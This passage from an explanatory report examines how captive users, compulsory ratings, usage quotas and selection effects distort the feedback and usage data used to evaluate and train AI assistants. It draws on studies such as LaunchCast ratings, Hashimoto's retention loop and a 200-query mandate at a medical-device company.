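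People who dislike a service but can't leave may decide that complaining is pointless. After their survey, Furrer and colleagues interviewed 20 railway, postal and mobile phone customers and found three common responses to captivity. Some customers complained to the provider, usually with little hope of success. One railway passenger wrote to customer service, never got a reply and concluded that nobody had listened. Others resigned themselves to the service, including one who compared collecting a parcel from the post office to taking out the garbage. Most commonly, customers complained to family and friends, which made them feel better but didn't change the service.

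An earlier dissertation, *Service Provision When Consumers Have Nowhere Else to Go* (Rayburn, 2013), found similar behaviour among clients of public social services. They felt dependent and powerless. Some gave up, while others tried to regain some control over their dealings with staff.

If captive users of an assistant behave in the same way, many of their complaints will never reach the developer. In the earlier formula, resignation would lower r₀, the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a rating, and so make the score too favourable. But pressing thumbs-down takes much less effort than writing to a railway, so people might do it even if they expect it to change nothing. Resignation could also make satisfied users less likely to rate, which would offset some of the effect on the score.

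### Being watched

People may also change their behaviour if they think someone with power over them can see it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this by hiring 450 freelancers to categorise images. Each worker gave an initial answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and decided whether to switch. The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist's evaluations would help decide which 30% of workers could return for a second session at $20. In one group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

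Workers who knew that the specialist could see their use of the AI switched less often, in 26.2% of cases compared with 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they did worse work to avoid looking dependent on the AI. This happened even though Almog told them that the specialist would judge candidates only on their likely accuracy in another session of the same task. Workers in a third group also learned that the specialist had been assured of their good track records, but this didn't reduce the effect.

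Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog rehired some of the workers to evaluate others, the evaluators penalised people for relying on the AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than getting one more answer wrong.

The experiment bears directly on implicit feedback, though it didn't ask workers to rate the AI. Developers may treat accepting a suggestion as a sign that it was good. Acceptance in the experiment fell by about 14% because of who was watching, and a developer looking only at acceptance rates might have concluded that the AI had got worse.

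The direction of this effect probably depends on what people think the observer wants. The workers in Almog's study expected the specialist to think less of them for relying on AI. Employees who are required to use AI have more reason to think their manager wants enthusiasm, which fits Hale's finding that some exaggerate how much AI has helped them. They might therefore accept more suggestions and give kinder ratings, even if their clicks were private. A person who claims benefits through a chatbot may not know whether a bad rating could affect her claim, and so may not risk giving one.

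### Answers without an opinion

Some ratings express no opinion. This is most likely when people have to answer, for example because a box asking them to choose between two responses stays on screen until they do. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no view on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls these answers non-attitudes and cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

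Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored an assistant's routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified another 14 as constructed preferences, opinions that people form on the spot from whatever they notice. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

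Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar items that the same person had scored, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The raters were annotators, not captive users, and nobody compared compulsory ratings with optional ones. But annotators have to give a score even when there is almost nothing to judge, much like a user who can't dismiss a rating box.

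We can calculate what random clicks would do to a score. Suppose that a share e of raters click at random, while the rest answer truthfully and a share p of all raters are satisfied. If random clicking is equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied raters, the observed share of thumbs-up is

U = (1 − e)·p + e/2

If 30% of raters click at random, an assistant that satisfies 80% of raters will score 71%, and one that satisfies 20% will score 29%. Random clicks pull scores toward 50%, which makes good assistants look worse, bad ones look better, and improvements look smaller. An improvement from 60% to 70% would appear as a rise from 57% to 64%.

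Careless answers may also favour one side. If people dismiss a box by pressing the nearest button, that button will gain votes however many people respond. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent ones. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the pattern is still a reason not to assume that careless answers will cancel out in a large dataset.

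### Which conditions predict harsher, kinder or emptier ratings?

The evidence supports the tentative predictions about captive users summarised below. "Kinder" and "harsher" are relative to the score the same users would have given if they had been free to leave but had stayed and rated the service.

| Condition | Likely effect on ratings | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Users think the requirement might still be dropped | Harsher | Experiments on proposed laws by Laurin and colleagues |
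| The requirement is settled and users seldom think about it | Kinder | The same experiments, and later work on attention |
| Users feel trapped or unfairly treated | Harsher | Surveys of captive customers, which can't establish the cause |
| Users think that complaints achieve nothing | Fewer complaints, so a kinder score | Interviews by Furrer and colleagues |
| Users think that a manager who favours AI can see their ratings | Kinder | Indirect evidence from Almog and Hale |
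| Users must give a rating before they can continue | Emptier, and often closer to 50% | Inconsistent annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues |

The prediction about managers seems the most plausible of these for assistants at work, because an employee has an obvious reason to please her manager and loses nothing by giving a thumbs-up. The predictions about settled and uncertain requirements are based on experiments, but they also assume that people's feelings about a rule carry over to the tool the rule makes them use.

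Several of these conditions can apply at once, and they can change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose a company announces a compulsory trial in January, makes the requirement permanent in March and starts showing ratings to managers in June. If these predictions are right, the assistant's ratings would dip in January, recover in the spring and rise again in the summer. A developer who saw only the ratings might credit the improvement to its latest update.

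## What do recommender systems show about who rates, who leaves and what clicks mean?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which songs, films, products or posts to show each person, usually by learning from what people have rated, bought or clicked. Companies were training them on user feedback long before AI assistants existed, so researchers have had time to compare that feedback with what people actually think. Because nearly everyone they studied was a willing user, this research can't measure the effect of captivity. It does show how much feedback can differ from opinion when people are free to leave, which gives developers a baseline for comparison with captive users.

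### The songs people choose to rate

In the Yahoo survey, about 65% of radio listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The survey was part of a larger study. Yahoo's LaunchCast service streamed songs to listeners, who could rate the current song from one to five stars. For three weeks in 2006, Marlin and colleagues used a link in the player to invite American listeners to take part, and 35,786 did. Most of the results concern 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten of the study's songs during ordinary listening.

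Each participant was asked to rate ten songs, picked at random from a pool of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. Developers rarely have ratings like these, which don't depend on what people feel like rating. The researchers compared them with ratings that the same people had chosen to give to songs from the same pool. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, someone rated a song they had already rated while listening, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the difference came from which songs people chose to rate, not from participants becoming stricter.

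Participants also reported how often they rated songs, depending on what they thought of them:

| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Often | Infrequently or very infrequently | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Like | 73% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Neutral | 37% | 27% | 34% | 2% |
| Don't like | 64% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| Hate | 78% | 12% | 3% | 7% |

LaunchCast listeners said they rated most songs that provoked a reaction, but were much less likely to rate songs that left them indifferent. In *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues later called this an apathy effect and traced it to the design of the service. Listeners could control what LaunchCast played only by rating songs, so they had good reason to rate the ones they wanted to hear again or never hear again, and little reason to rate the rest.

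The ratings people had given don't fit this account so well. Using data from 400 of the participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a listener was to have rated a song, depending on how many stars the listener would give it. The chance was 22.5% for a five-star song, 6.3% for a four-star song and between 1.1% and 2.7% for anything lower. Listeners were about 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song, even though 90% of listeners said they often or very often rated songs they hated.

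Both can be true, because people rate only what they hear. LaunchCast used earlier ratings to choose songs, so listeners probably seldom heard music they would have hated. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) found a similar pattern in the MovieLens and Netflix datasets, where the most-rated films also tended to have the highest ratings. Vernade and Cappé don't claim to know the cause, but one likely reason is that people avoid films they expect to dislike.

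Not asking an assistant a question is the equivalent of not hearing a song. A willing user who finds the assistant bad at spreadsheets will stop asking it about them, so its failures there will drop out of the ratings even though the user hasn't left. An employee who has to use it for spreadsheets will keep seeing those failures. Captive users should therefore see a larger share of bad answers than willing users do, and this, rather than resentment, could explain some of the gap between the two groups' scores.

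Like LaunchCast listeners with neutral songs, users of AI assistants probably tend not to rate unremarkable answers, since doing so takes effort and gains them nothing. They may be less eager than the listeners to rate everything else. A listener could expect a rating to affect the music they heard later, whereas a thumbs-down on an assistant's answer usually has no visible result. Marlin and colleagues expect opinions to influence feedback wherever people can choose what to rate, but they think the form of that influence will depend on the incentives each system creates.

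The participants were also volunteers who regularly used a radio service they could switch off. The study compares songs people chose to rate with songs a researcher picked for them. It can't show how people would rate a station they had to listen to.

Selective rating also makes predictions less accurate. Marlin and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the ratings people had chosen to give, and its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. More complex versions fitted those ratings better but did slightly worse on the random songs.

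A developer might never notice such errors. The later paper gives an extreme case in which people only rate songs they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings would learn to predict five stars for everything, and testing it on ratings held back from training would reveal no errors, because those would all be five stars too. Similarly, a developer who trains an assistant on feedback from one office and tests it on more feedback from that office could miss whatever the office's ratings leave out.

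### Who buys and who reviews

Most people who review a product chose to buy it, so online reviews go through an extra stage of selection. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than 4 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. The average rating was about four stars in each category. Products typically had many five-star reviews, fewer one-star reviews and relatively few in between, so a chart of the ratings looks roughly like a J.

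They attributed this shape to two kinds of selection. Purchasing bias arises because people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, and so never review it. Under-reporting bias arises because buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than buyers who are delighted or angry. In the published version of the research, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) renamed purchasing bias "acquisition bias", which better fits an assistant that people may use without paying.

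To find out what reviews would look like without either bias, they gave a randomly selected music CD to 66 students and asked them all to review it. Sixty did, and their average rating was 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 for the same CD on Amazon. Fewer than 10% of the students' reviews gave one or five stars, whereas more than 60% of the Amazon reviews did.

The experiment gives useful evidence that voluntary reviews exaggerate how divided people are, but it removed both biases at once, so it can't show how much of the 0.42-star gap came from each. It also covered only one CD, and the students may have had different tastes from the people who bought it.

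Like those students, an employee with a compulsory assistant uses a product that someone else chose. Purchasing bias should therefore be much weaker among captive users. Under-reporting bias should persist as long as rating is optional, because being required to use an assistant gives people no obvious reason to rate answers they find mediocre.

Suppose that of 100 people, 10 would give an assistant one star, 20 two stars, 40 three, 20 four and 10 five, for an average of 3.0. If the assistant is optional, half of the people who would give it one or two stars might never start using it. If 40% of users with extreme opinions (one or five stars) then leave a rating, and 10% of the others do, the average rating will be 3.4. If an employer makes all 100 people use the assistant and their rating habits stay the same, the average will be 3.0.

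In this example, captivity corrects the average only because the opinions are symmetrical. The ratings still misrepresent the workforce, since half of them are at one extreme or the other, compared with 20% of opinions. A manager might conclude that employees are sharply split over the assistant when most find it passable.

The opinions that go missing also vary by platform. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that dissatisfied customers are prominent in Amazon's reviews but tend to keep quiet on eBay. A developer therefore can't apply a correction factor from either site to an assistant, let alone to one with captive users, who may have their own reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

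### What happens when badly served users leave?

A buyer who has a bad experience on eBay may leave the site altogether without rating the seller, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a blog post about research by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis. In a field experiment described in Chicago Booth's *making bid for more accurate ebay seller profiles*, Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search rankings so that some buyers were more likely to see high-quality sellers. Those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again, which gives exit selection some experimental support, at least in shopping.

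Retraining on the people who remain can then drive away more of the badly served users, as in the earlier example of young customers moving to a new platform. The best-known analysis of this loop is *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). Its example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a minority accent, and so loses the speakers whose data would help it improve.

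In their model, the number of people in a group changes each round according to a simple rule:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The more errors the system makes for a group, the smaller the share of its users who stay. After each round, the company retrains the system to minimise the average error across the remaining users, so larger groups have more influence.

Suppose that 600 users want brief answers from an assistant and 400 want detailed ones. The more the assistant learns from one group, the worse it serves the other. For simplicity, assume that the percentage of bad answers each group gets is half the other group's percentage of all users. At first, 20% of answers are bad for users who want brief ones, and 30% are bad for users who want detail. Each month, the percentage of a group that leaves equals the percentage of its answers that are bad, a retention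 rule that Hashimoto and colleagues use in some of their examples. No new users join.

| Month | Users who want brief answers | Users who want detail | Bad answers, brief group | Bad answers, detail group | Bad answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 480 | 280 | 18% | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 392 | 192 | 16% | 34% | 22% |
| 4 | 327 | 127 | 14% | 36% | 20% |

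By the fourth month, people who want detail have fallen from 40% to 28% of users, and their answers have got worse. Yet the overall share of bad answers has fallen, because fewer of the badly served people remain. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes this point about Hashimoto and colleagues' model. A developer who tracked only average quality would think each version was an improvement.

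If all 1,000 people were captive and kept giving feedback, every month would match the table's first row. People who want detail would still get worse answers than the others, but they would keep supplying 40% of the training data and their answers would not deteriorate. The overall share of bad answers would stay at 24%, so by the fourth month this assistant would look worse than the one with willing users, even though it served the minority better.

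Hashimoto and colleagues showed mathematically that two groups of equal size, receiving equally good service, can become unequal after a small random imbalance in their numbers. This happens if improving the service for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and if people leave quickly enough when quality falls. In one simulation with two equal groups, a simple classifier was about equally accurate for both at first, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Captive users are less likely to leave when service is poor, and if poor service did not make people leave, a small imbalance in numbers would not keep growing in this way.

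The loop can also run without anyone leaving, because training depends on who supplies data, and captive users can stop supplying it while they keep using the assistant. If the people who want detail decide that complaining is pointless, as many of the Swiss railway and postal customers did, their share of the feedback could shrink just as it does in the table. The company would still have 1,000 active users, so it couldn't see the change in its usage figures.

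This loop has more support in theory than in evidence from real products. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it with an autocomplete program. They trained versions of the program on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then paid 1,000 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to retype tweets with its help. Participants rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a program. The researchers used those answers to simulate how the two dialect groups would grow or shrink over time.

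Participants in this test only said whether they would stop using the program, which is easier than actually stopping. The researchers also assigned each participant a dialect to type, so a person copying tweets in African-American English did not necessarily speak it. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that the loop reinforces itself under other models of why people leave, but that result is also theoretical.

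The effect may be weaker in AI assistants. Most of their abilities come from their initial training on text, so losing a group's feedback would not erase an assistant's ability to serve that group. An assistant can also give brief answers to one person and detailed ones to another, if it can infer what each wants. The loop is a greater danger where the assistant needs a single default, such as the length of an answer when the user hasn't specified one.

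### Engagement and stated preference

Many recommender systems rely mainly on engagement, a form of implicit feedback such as replying to a post or watching a video. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a post for at least two minutes. The assumption is that people engage with what they want to see.

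*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order, without knowing which was which, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

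Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary), and they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed considerably more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The extra time therefore came with very little extra satisfaction overall, and with less satisfaction with political tweets.

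These differences are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The survey also measured opinions of individual tweets at one moment, which may not match how people feel after an evening of scrolling.

Asking people what they want comes closer to measuring their satisfaction than counting their clicks does, but it doesn't guarantee a feed that is good for them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

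The warning against treating engagement as approval should apply at least as strongly to captive users. Twitter's users could close the app or switch to the chronological feed, so their engagement was voluntary even when they didn't enjoy it. A captive user may continue a conversation only because the task requires it. But the size of the gap between engagement and approval on Twitter shouldn't carry over to captive users, because their gap has a different cause. Twitter's algorithm found posts that held people's attention without pleasing them, whereas an employer can require people to keep using an assistant that neither holds their attention nor pleases them.

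Surveys of captive users may also be less reliable than this one, because employees may not be candid with a company that requires them to use the assistant.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

A click can also be an attempt to influence what the system does next. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a week of similar ones. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them over two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the listener did, so any differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

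Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, while others learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group received no such information. People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among people who thought listening time mattered. The music came from the same random pool, so a developer would have been wrong to take the extra clicks as a sign of stronger opinions.

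Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it would learn what the general population liked. People expecting personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time, apparently because they were using the session to teach the system their tastes rather than to enjoy the music.

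Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, particularly when the instructions mentioned likes. But a wish to please can't easily explain all the results, because people expecting personal recommendations also clicked more on controls the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and rewind.

When asked about their habits outside the experiment, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping what an algorithm showed them. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied considerably between attempts. In one clear answer, a participant who had given a thumbs-up to a song by the band Blink-182 explained, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". The participant was using the rating to request similar music, so a system that took it as praise for the song would have wrongly learned that the participant liked it.

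Whether users of an assistant behave like this probably depends on how they think their feedback is used. If a company uses ratings to train a reward model for everyone, one person's thumbs-down will hardly affect the answers that person receives later. People who understand this have little reason to try to steer later answers, much like the participants who thought they were helping to measure general taste. But many users may not know how the training works, or may assume that an assistant that remembers their conversations also learns from their clicks.

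Captive users who believe their ratings affect their own answers have more reason to steer than willing users do, because they expect to use the assistant for a long time and can't switch to a better one. In the experiment, the prospect of personal recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes for people who often used music services, compared with 1.5 for people who rarely used them. Frequent users presumably had more to gain from good recommendations, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

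Captive users may also give feedback to influence their employer rather than the assistant. They might press thumbs-down in protest to get the requirement dropped, or press thumbs-up on poor answers because they fear losing a useful tool. No study of recommender systems tests this directly, since people don't rate music to persuade an employer. But Cen and colleagues' results make it plausible, because their participants changed how they clicked after reading a few words about what the clicks would do.

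## What do usage figures measure when people have to use an assistant?

When people choose to use a product, heavy use is a reasonable sign that they find it worthwhile, because they could spend the time on something else. Employers who count how often captive users turn to an assistant can give them a reason to use it that is unrelated to its answers. If there is a quota, some of the recorded use happens only to meet it.

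### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence comes from the Chinese medical-device company that required employees to send its internal assistant 200 queries a month. The company built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and fine-tuned it on internal technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. According to Gong and colleagues, a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to produce a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 for a manual search. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in March 2025, its first month.

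The mandate began on the last day of March. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once. By the end of June, 59.1% had, four times the share three months earlier. About two-fifths of the staff had never sent a query, despite the threat of warnings and fines. The mandate made the users much less self-selected, but the log still contained nothing from the most reluctant employees.

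The researchers had the text and time of every query, so they could see how employees met the target. Among employees' nonzero monthly totals, 12% were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no higher than 220. People who used the assistant only when it helped them would have no reason to stop at the same round number. Employees also hurried to reach the target at the end of the month, when each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

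Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. They also had a language model sort the queries into three groups: clearly connected to the employee's job, only loosely connected to work, and personal or off-task. They gave the model the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date or the target in force, so knowledge of the target could not have influenced its labels. On 1,000 random queries, its labels agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance, was 0.815 out of a possible 1). Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task.

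The true share of insincere queries could be lower or higher than 31%. The off-task examples include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3. Employees may well have wanted those answers, even if their employer gained nothing. But someone could also fill the quota with plausible, differently worded questions about medical devices, and the classifier would count them all as work.

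A simple model shows why a quota makes usage so hard to interpret. Suppose an employee has n questions a month that she would ask anyway, and must reach a target of T. If she makes up any shortfall with filler, her recorded usage is

u = max(n, T)

An employee who has 40 questions of her own and a target of 200 queries adds 160 filler queries. If the assistant improves and she has 80 questions for it, she adds 120 filler queries and her total is still 200, whereas a willing user's total would have doubled. If her employer halves the target instead, her total halves, although the assistant is no worse. As long as she has fewer questions than the target, her usage depends on the target and not on the assistant's quality.

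### What disappeared when the target fell

We can check the model against what happened in July 2025, when headquarters halved the requirement to 100 queries after branches reported that employees found 200 time-consuming and difficult. It did not look at usage or query content before deciding. In Hirschman's terms, employees who couldn't easily leave used voice instead, and it worked. A chart of total usage would probably have made the original mandate look successful.

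Headquarters announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, another eight switched by December, and 15 kept the old target all year. As a result, employees under both targets used the same assistant for several months.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users' monthly totals exactly on target | 12% | 11% |
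| Active users' monthly totals more than 10% above target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

These comparisons are descriptive, as are all the results for the original mandate, because the company imposed it on every branch at once and left no comparison group. Gong and colleagues estimated the effect of lowering the target by comparing changes in branches that had switched with changes over the same months in branches that had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between employees and of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. It gives a causal estimate if the two sets of branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. They found no sign that the trends diverged before the switch, and a branch's size and earlier usage did not predict when it switched.

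Lowering the target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26, about 90% of the decline. Other work-related queries fell by fewer than 3, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The 90% estimate fell to 73% when the researchers allowed each branch to follow its own trend over time, but under either analysis, most of the lost usage had been of little value to the employer.

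The analysis follows the same employees over time, so a change in who was using the assistant can't easily explain the result. The same people behaved differently when the pressure eased, so coercion had been affecting their usage. Even employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate cut their usage, by about 53 queries a month compared with 23 for everyone else. People who chose a tool freely can therefore also produce misleading usage figures once a quota applies to them.

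Employees who had been making close to 200 queries a month cut back most, by about 59 queries. About a third of that reduction came from queries that were neither repeated nor off-task. Some of these may have been useful questions, but others may have been filler realistic enough to pass as work.

Under the lower target, employees also sent about 11 more of the most specific queries each month, such as those naming a particular product and customer. A developer looking for realistic examples of work would have found more of them in the smaller log.

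The researchers had individual sales figures for more than 500 employees in eight branches. Lowering the target raised their monthly sales by 7%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 15%. Treating this estimate as causal also requires assuming similar trends, and the estimate relies on few branches. The salespeople may have had more time to sell, used the assistant better or avoided the end-of-month rush, and the data can't separate these explanations. Their queries fell by about 30 a month after the target was lowered, so a manager who judged the assistant's value by queries would have seen a decline even though sales rose.

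Gong and colleagues measured queries, not ratings, and they could not see whether employees used the answers. Their results are strong evidence that compulsion distorts implicit feedback, but they don't show whether an employee hurrying to reach 200 queries would have pressed thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing.

### Token counts and leaderboards

American technology companies have had similar trouble with a cruder measure, the number of tokens an employee's AI tools process. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to inflate their counts and climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers.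 Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker.

High counts can also reflect productive work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. But nobody could tell from the count alone whether an employee was working like that engineer or running pointless tasks, and the press reports don't establish how common the pointless tasks were.

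Several companies soon changed course, largely because of the cost. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) reported that Uber's cap was $1,500 a month per employee. Meta had previously counted AI use in performance reviews. In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described the same retreat.

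Some employers still set quotas, however, according to the Washington Post report of November 2026, quoted by Slashdot. The report also cited research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, which found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term but tend to leave employees feeling devalued and disengaged later. Employees then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking about it.

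A usage cap can distort the figures in the other direction. An employee with a limited budget may accept a mediocre answer rather than use more of it on a second attempt, and a developer could mistake that for satisfaction. When a company replaces a leaderboard with a cap, usage may fall sharply even though the assistant works as well as before.

### Assistants that users cannot remove

A company can put an assistant where people will keep encountering it, even though consumer apps don't set quotas. Meta AI in WhatsApp is the best-documented case. In its July 2025 decision to open an investigation, the Italian Competition Authority wrote that users did not appear able to remove the Meta AI icon or its search bar. Users could start a chat with a rival such as ChatGPT by adding it as a contact, but Meta AI stayed prominent on the main screen.

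Users can limit the assistant without removing it. Heise's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* describes Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that blocks Meta AI from a particular chat. According to EFF, a digital-rights organisation, the setting is off by default and users have to turn it on separately for each chat. If somebody in an unprotected chat asks Meta AI a question, Meta can use that part of the conversation for AI training. As of May 2026, users in many regions could still mute or limit the assistant but not uninstall it, according to *How to Disable Meta AI in WhatsApp*, a guide from the Swiss phone company yallo. A phone company is not an authority on Meta's software, but yallo's account agrees with the earlier ones.

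The Italian case began with a concern about how Meta AI was gaining users. Meta had added the assistant to WhatsApp in March 2025 without users asking for it. The Italian Competition Authority argued that Meta might be "imposing" the service and moving WhatsApp's customers into a new market "not through merit-based competition". Meta told Reuters, in a statement quoted by Verdict, that free access gave Italians "the choice to use AI in a place they already know".

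Meta and the authority could both be right. Use is voluntary, but the number of people who tap the blue circle depends on how many people have WhatsApp and how prominent the circle is, as well as how good the assistant is. Some recorded use may also be accidental, because Meta AI shares the search bar and a person searching for an old message might start a conversation with it.

The case later focused on whether rival assistants could operate in WhatsApp. In November, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its investigation to cover new terms that excluded these rivals, along with new Meta AI features. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend those terms (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025).

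The European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp because, in its preliminary view, the fee Meta charged them amounted in practice to a ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to comply. The order can last for up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

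These orders did not require Meta to let users switch Meta AI off. The Italian authority closed its case without ruling on whether adding the assistant to WhatsApp was unlawful, and the Commission had not reached a final decision. But rivals' access to WhatsApp does affect how we should interpret Meta AI's usage. For months, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant in WhatsApp, so people who wanted help without leaving the app had to use it. If people can choose between several assistants there and still pick Meta AI, their use is better evidence that they prefer it, though still imperfect while Meta AI has the most prominent place on the screen.

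### Using a product while wishing it did not exist

People may also use a product often, without an employer requiring it or a built-in button prompting it, and still prefer a world without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, to have students at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. The researchers tied the answers to real payments to give participants a reason to be honest.

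The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists would normally take those amounts as the value people get from each platform. Yet the average user would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

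These answers are consistent. If we take the TikTok averages at face value and count a month in which no student uses it as zero, a student who uses TikTok along with everyone else is $28 worse off. A student who leaves while the others stay loses another $59, for a total of $87. Each student controls only whether to stay or leave, and staying is the better option, so students keep using TikTok. A company's usage figures record only that choice, so the company can't tell from them that many users would prefer that nobody used the product.

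The students were asked about a four-week break, and they may have misjudged how they would feel. Wanting a shared break may also be a weaker preference than wanting the platform to disappear for good. Still, the difference between the two sets of answers is large. It casts doubt on clicks and also on the amount of money people demand to give up a product, which can overstate how glad they are that it exists.

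WhatsApp could well hold people in the same way, because leaving it means losing touch with contacts who stay. That would explain why people tolerate Meta AI when they don't want it, but not why they would use it, since they can ignore it and still message their friends. A similar trap could form at work, even if employers don't require anyone to use an assistant. If employees think they need one to keep up with colleagues who use it, all of them might use it heavily even though most would prefer that nobody did. This is a conjecture, since the experiments covered only social media, but such a trap would be hard to detect from usage figures.

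### Compelled use as training data

Gong and colleagues do not report that the medical-device company trained its assistant on employees' queries. A developer who trained on such a log would first have to deal with the filler. In the optimisation stage of training, developers have the assistant respond to a collection of requests, which they may draw from real use. If 31% of those requests were repeated or off-task, much of this training would go to requests that few employees needed help with. A sample from the last days of the month would be worse, because employees repeated themselves most as the deadline approached.

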